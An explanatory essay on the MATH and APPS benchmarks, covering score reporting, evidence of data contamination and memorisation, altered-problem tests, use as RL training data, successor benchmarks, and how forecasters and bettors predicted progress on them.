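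Anthropic reported 70.2% on APPS for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, without any examples in the prompt. It didn't specify in its results table which problems it used, how many attempts the model had, or whether the score is strict accuracy or the test case average. GPT-Neo scored 1.12% on strict accuracy and 10.15% on the test case average in 2021, so readers can't safely compare the 70.2% with the other scores.

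One small model's APPS scores vary widely with the test conditions. *Magicoder* (2023) tested DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct on 300 APPS problems, and the model scored 10.3%. In the survey, the same model scores from 4.3% to 14.0%, depending on the method.

The survey also reports results on APPS-ET, a version of APPS with extra test cases. GPT-3.5's score fell from 22.0% to 7.7% with one method and from 35.7% to 10.3% with another. If the problems were otherwise the same, about two thirds of the programs that passed the original tests failed the stricter ones. This fits the high share of false positives that people found by reading accepted programs. Even a true 70% on APPS might therefore overstate how many problems a model had solved.

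Published results from 2025 and 2026 don't appear to include an APPS score near the maximum. Current models could probably reach one, given their results on harder programming tasks, but developers switched to other benchmarks first. One likely reason is that APPS problems and solutions have been public for years, so models may have trained on them. LiveCodeBench keeps collecting new problems from AtCoder, Codeforces and LeetCode, so researchers can limit a test to problems that appeared after a model's training data ended.

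An APPS problem is a self-contained puzzle, while most professional programming involves changing existing software. In repository-level tests, a model works on a whole project. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, has 132 tasks in real open-source projects and measures whether a maintainer would accept the model's change.

### Have the models seen the answers?

MATH has also been public since 2021, and there is direct evidence that some models memorised parts of it. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the beginning of each MATH-500 problem. One prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", which could begin many different questions. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B continued with the rest of the problem, "it true that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power?", and correctly answered 7.

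When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mathematical version of this model, only the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of problems. It also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, were 3.8% and 2.4%.

| First 60% of the problem, rest reproduced exactly | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
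|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, so its failure on the 2025 problems is what we would expect if it had memorised the older ones. If it were only good at guessing how contest problems end, it should have guessed some of the new endings too. A model that can reproduce a problem may also be able to solve it, so these figures don't show how much of its MATH-500 score came from memory.

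Contamination also misled researchers studying training methods. Some had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's MATH-500 score even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues repeated this, giving every answer, right or wrong, a 50% chance of a reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved noticeably, while Llama improved little or got worse. Part of Qwen's gain was recovery from the chat format used at the start, which had lowered its score.

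The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that Qwen couldn't have seen. Only correct rewards gave steady improvement on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of the same contamination in the newer Qwen3-8B but no memorisation effect in Llama or OLMo, another open model. A higher MATH-500 score for a Qwen model is therefore poor evidence that a new training method works.

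### Altered problems and new contests

Changing the problems is another way to test for memorisation. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 doctoral students write two new versions of each of 279 level 5 problems. The simple version has a different answer but needs the same method. The hard version looks similar but needs a different and more difficult method. The models weren't allowed to run code, because a program could solve many of the problems by trying every possibility.

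| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The simple changes barely affected the two reasoning models, which is strong evidence that they weren't just recalling stored answers. The drop on the hard versions is more difficult to interpret, since any solver should do worse on harder problems.

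Some of the mistakes do seem to come from applying a memorised method where it no longer works. One original problem asks for the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten around a table, sit next to each other. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle of the three, so the probability is a third as large, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original question and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues read 20 failures and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorised methods, though these shares are rough because there were so few cases.

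Models also do well on contests written after MATH, which is the best reply to the worry about contamination. Epoch AI analysed results on the 2025 AIME and two olympiads, mostly from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions. Several public models scored above 95% on AIME questions 1 to 13. AIME questions are roughly level 5 on MATH's scale, so these models could solve new problems about as hard as the hardest in MATH.

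GPT-5 got 69% on the last two questions of each AIME paper, although that is only four problems. Experimental models did better at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where they solved five of the six new problems. Later scores on the same contests are weaker evidence because the models' training data could have included the problems. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 99.0% on Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark*, but it came out months after the contest.

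The leading models' high MATH scores mostly reflect a real ability to solve competition problems with short answers. A small model's high score may not reflect that ability, especially if the model is from the Qwen family.

### MATH and APPS as training material

Both benchmarks are also used as training data for reinforcement learning, because a program can compute the reward. On MATH, the reward is 1 if the model's final answer matches the stored one and 0 if not. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If all the solutions are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. On APPS, the test cases provide the reward, as in Salesforce's 2022 method CodeRL. False positives, which are wrong programs that happen to pass the tests, are a bigger problem in training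 than in testing because the model learns to repeat them.

PRM800K is also still in use. *LeanPRM* (2026) trained a model that checks proofs on 32,000 solutions from PRM800K, for comparison with its own training data. It used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for labelling each step correctly.

Training on the official training problems is allowed, but it can make scores on those problems a poor measure of ability. In the MATH-Perturb results, Llama 3.1 8B solved 45.1% of the original problems that came from the training set but only 24.4% of those from the test set. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% and 5.2% respectively, while o1-mini solved 93.9% and 94.8%. o1-mini may have learned methods that work equally well on both sets, or both sets may have been in its training data. These figures fit either explanation, but o1-mini's success on the simple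 changes favours the first.

### Successors

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that text-only tests are now obsolete if experts can solve the problems in a few hours and a program can easily mark the answers. It suggests adding images, setting much longer tasks, accepting answers that are hard to grade, or asking questions that no human can answer yet. FrontierMath: Open Problems takes the last approach, with unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check.

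Harder tests of the older type haven't stayed difficult for long. FrontierMath, also from Epoch AI, has expert-level problems in several tiers. GPT-5 scored 22% on the current version of tier 4, the hardest, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page now lists the best score by any model as 100%.

Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety worked with Scale AI on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The questions have definite answers, as in MATH, but specialists wrote and checked them, and they cover far more than school competitions do. A newer version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 revised questions, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, and 272 of them include an image.

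## How well did forecasters predict the progress?

In August 2021, paid forecasters predicted that the best MATH score would reach 52% by June 2025. A model scored 50.3% in June 2022, three years early. Forecasters who tried again after that result were much more accurate, though many still predicted too little progress. People also used APPS as a criterion in several forecasts and a bet, but no one has published the scores that would settle them.

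### The Hypermind contest

Steinhardt's research group commissioned six questions on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate predictions. Two questions were about how much computing power different countries and organisations would use. The other four each asked for the best score any model would have on one benchmark on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, a video-recognition test called Something Something v2, and a robustness test in which models classify small pictures altered to fool them. Steinhardt discussed the first forecasts in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), on the blog Bounded Regret.

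Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four dates. Forecasters assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores, and platforms like Hypermind typically pay by a rule that rewards people for stating the probabilities they believe. Under one such rule, the penalty is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely then expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50%, and 0.30 for saying 100%.

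When the best score on MATH was 6.9%, forecasters predicted 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt wrote that he wasn't sure even the top of his own range for 2025 would have included 50%, and that the forecasters' trend, which would reach about 80% by 2028, "still just seems wild to me".

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
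| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (altered pictures) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. If the four questions were independent and the intervals well judged, two or more misses would happen only about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU aren't really independent, since both depend on progress in language models, so two misses through bad luck are somewhat more likely than that.

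Robustness was the only benchmark to fall short of its forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, because it suggested that capabilities were improving faster than safety. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from one benchmark in one year and the result was still inside the 90% interval.

The size of the error on MATH also depended on chance, because Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the best eligible score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. This timing doesn't explain the errors in the forecasts for later years.

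### Were the forecasters just bad at it?

Steinhardt considered several explanations that would make the result less surprising. One was the low pay, which averaged only about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each date, because the contest had 60 to 70 participants. Another was Hypermind's interface, which limited how widely people could spread their probabilities on some questions. The forecasters might also have lacked skill, or been better at geopolitics than at AI.

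The interface probably mattered more for MMLU than for MATH. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his predictions, called his MATH forecast "quite poor" and said he hadn't used the widest spread allowed. On a more flexible platform, he would have given high scores more weight, but he was 90% sure that he would still have given a score of 50.3% or higher less than a 5% chance. For MMLU, he thought there was about a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the result inside his 90% interval.

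A separate forecast suggests that better pay and better software weren't enough to correct the errors. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Its members used a tool that allowed any probability distribution. They gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3% by 2026, and Minerva reached that level four years earlier. Samotsvety was more pessimistic than the Hypermind crowd, whose central forecast for 2025 was 52%.

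Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse still. He had expected slower progress than the Hypermind forecasters, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did. But hardly any researchers had recorded a prediction, so he was relying mostly on impressions from conversations.

### The second round

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecast for June 2023, after an hour's discussion with his research group. The first of their two main approaches was to extend the recent trend. By their estimate, the best score had risen about 2.9 points a month since the MATH paper, and another year at that pace would bring it to 85.1%. Because progress on a new benchmark often slows after a large early jump, they assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%.

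They also looked for specific improvements. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva had found a correct solution among its 256 attempts on at least 68% of problems, but majority voting picked the right answer on only 43.4%, so a better way of choosing among them could add many points. They expected this, more training data and other changes to add about 21 points if a large organisation made the effort, which again gave 71%. They put the chance of no significant progress at 12%. Steinhardt then raised the median to 73%, partly because the forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its members' predictions, was 74%.

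| Forecast for MATH in June 2023 | Median |
|---|---|
| Hypermind, August 2021 | 21% |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% |
| **Result** | **69.6%** |

The result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, so he had slightly overestimated progress. The Metaculus crowd later became more optimistic. Its median forecast for June 2023 reached 76.3%, and the result fell just below the range the crowd considered 50% likely.

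The 69.6% was OpenAI's majority-voting score. The same paper's 78.2% didn't count, because the judge model behind it had trained on problems from the original test set. If it had counted, it would have been at about the 64th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, by interpolation between the percentiles he published, so his forecast looks good either way. He also found that most of the improvements he had listed did happen, but that he had forgotten newer models would train on more data as well as being larger.

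Hypermind's second forecast for MATH was also reasonable. Its MMLU forecast was again far too low, so Steinhardt ranked its forecasters last overall. The ranking is based on only two benchmarks, so it is weak evidence of who will forecast best next time.

Steinhardt doesn't appear to have published reviews of the 2024 and 2025 rounds, but other results show that Hypermind's original forecasts for those years were also far too low. The forecast for June 2024 was 31%, but Claude 3 Opus had already scored 73.7% in March. For June 2025 it was 52%, and a Metaculus question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?*, had resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. The Metaculus crowd's last forecast was 95%, but this shows little foresight, since OpenAI had announced a score of about 95% for o1 in September 2024.

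### The Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, so some participants made their first forecasts before Minerva came out. The 169 participants included experts in AI and other fields as well as superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record of predictions. They forecast risks such as nuclear war, pandemics and dangerous AI, and tried to change each other's minds.

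At first, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024. Minerva came close to 55% within weeks, and the superforecasters raised their forecasts. One participant cited the first Hypermind results as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

Forecasters still underestimated the progress. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, organisers from the Forecasting Research Institute scored the questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

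| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but they too thought each outcome was less likely than not. Across all 38 resolved questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

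The institute also checked whether participants who predicted the short-run questions more accurately had different views on long-term risks, such as the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. However, the accuracy scores covered every subject, and only a few questions were about AI, so a link between skill at forecasting AI and views on AI risk would be hard to detect.

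### Should a model be allowed a calculator?

In August 2023, researchers reported that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3% on MATH, almost 15 points above the result used to settle the June forecasts. The score came too late to affect those forecasts, but it led to an argument about whether scores achieved by running code should count in later years.

Hendrycks argued that models should not use calculators or programs on MATH, because its questions assumed no calculator, as did the AMC and AIME contests and the small test of human performance in the MATH paper. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a short program can often try all thousand and keep the one that works. In Hendrycks's view, a model that does this shows that it can set up a simple script, which is different from solving the problem. He did not object to calculators on MMLU, because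 many of the exams behind that benchmark allow them.

Steinhardt wasn't sure that the rules supported this. In an exchange on LessWrong (*All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*), he pointed out that the text of the Metaculus question didn't exclude calculators. Hendrycks replied that a comment on another Metaculus question had specified the rule in early 2022, and accepted that Steinhardt's question might not include it. Steinhardt's own forecast had listed calculators as a possible source of improvement and gave about a 50% chance that someone would try one.

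Another reader argued that results obtained with tools should count because what matters is what AI systems can do. The reader added that a calculator runs on the same kind of hardware as the model, and that a large enough model could in principle contain one. Hendrycks replied that human brains also calculate, yet exams can reasonably ban a particular device.

Hendrycks has the better case if the aim is to compare a score with those of the first models or of humans, since neither had tools. A test that forbids code is too strict for predicting what people will be able to do with AI, because models in ordinary use can often run code. A forecast can use either rule, but the question has to specify which one before anyone makes a prediction.

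### MATH and APPS in forecasts about general AI

Some people used the two benchmarks to define much larger milestones. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) requires a single system with several abilities, including at least 90% strict accuracy on APPS interview problems with one attempt at each, and an average of 90% on MMLU with at least 75% in every subject. The question opened nine months before APPS came out, so someone must have added the APPS condition later. At one point, the crowd's median date was April 2030, with a 50% chance of a date between October 2026 and April 2038.

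The APPS condition may be hard to check, since developers have mostly stopped running the benchmark. A system could be able to pass without having a published score. A smaller question from Metaculus (2022), about the best one-attempt scores on APPS introductory problems, has the same problem. It closed in September 2025 with a crowd forecast of 91.6% and was left unresolved.

The best-known bet involving MATH began in 2022, after a forum post gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was far too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet at even odds that no more than one event on a list would happen by the start of 2026. The list included:

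- a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator
- strict accuracy above 80% on APPS competition problems, with one attempt at each
- a score above 80% on every MMLU subject
- a gold medal in the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed olympiad test for AI
- a training run using either more than $10^{30}$ calculations or hardware worth $1 billion.

One reader of the offer predicted that no model would pass 90% on MATH even by 2030, arguing that this would need significant algorithmic improvements. Two people took the bet. Barnett said in November 2022 that he would probably lose, and conceded in March 2023, when the best MATH score was still 50.3%. Besiroglu conceded that December. Both conceded before any model had passed 90%, but they were right about where MATH scores were heading, since o1 passed that mark in 2024.

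No published APPS score comes near 80% on competition problems, so that condition apparently did not affect the outcome. Barnett and Besiroglu's loss is good evidence that they underestimated progress on such tests, but weaker evidence about the claim they were disputing, because a model can satisfy two conditions on the list without being extremely dangerous.

### How far the lesson extends

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the MATH and MMLU forecasts to support the claim that AI has consistently surprised experts for over a decade. The early forecasts and the tournament results fit that claim, but the paper also cites Steinhardt's second MATH forecast, which was slightly too high.

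The record of AI forecasts more broadly is also mixed. Open Philanthropy (2023) mentions an analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that had resolved by July 2021, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred. In a reply to Steinhardt, Lifland cited that analysis as a reason not to let a few benchmarks change one's views too much, although he thought MATH and MMLU mattered more than the average question.

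More recent forecasts have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median predictions with results on five benchmarks. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems (88% forecast, 80.9% actual), and underestimated it on Cybench, which uses cybersecurity contests (62% forecast, 82% actual). They were predicting about a year ahead, and for several of these tests they already had recent scores from strong models.

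The Hypermind forecasters had much less evidence in 2021. The only MATH results were for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and these gave little indication of what a different method could achieve. Large early jumps had also happened before. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it. The forecasters could have kept a low median for MATH in 2022 while assigning a much higher probability to a jump of that size.
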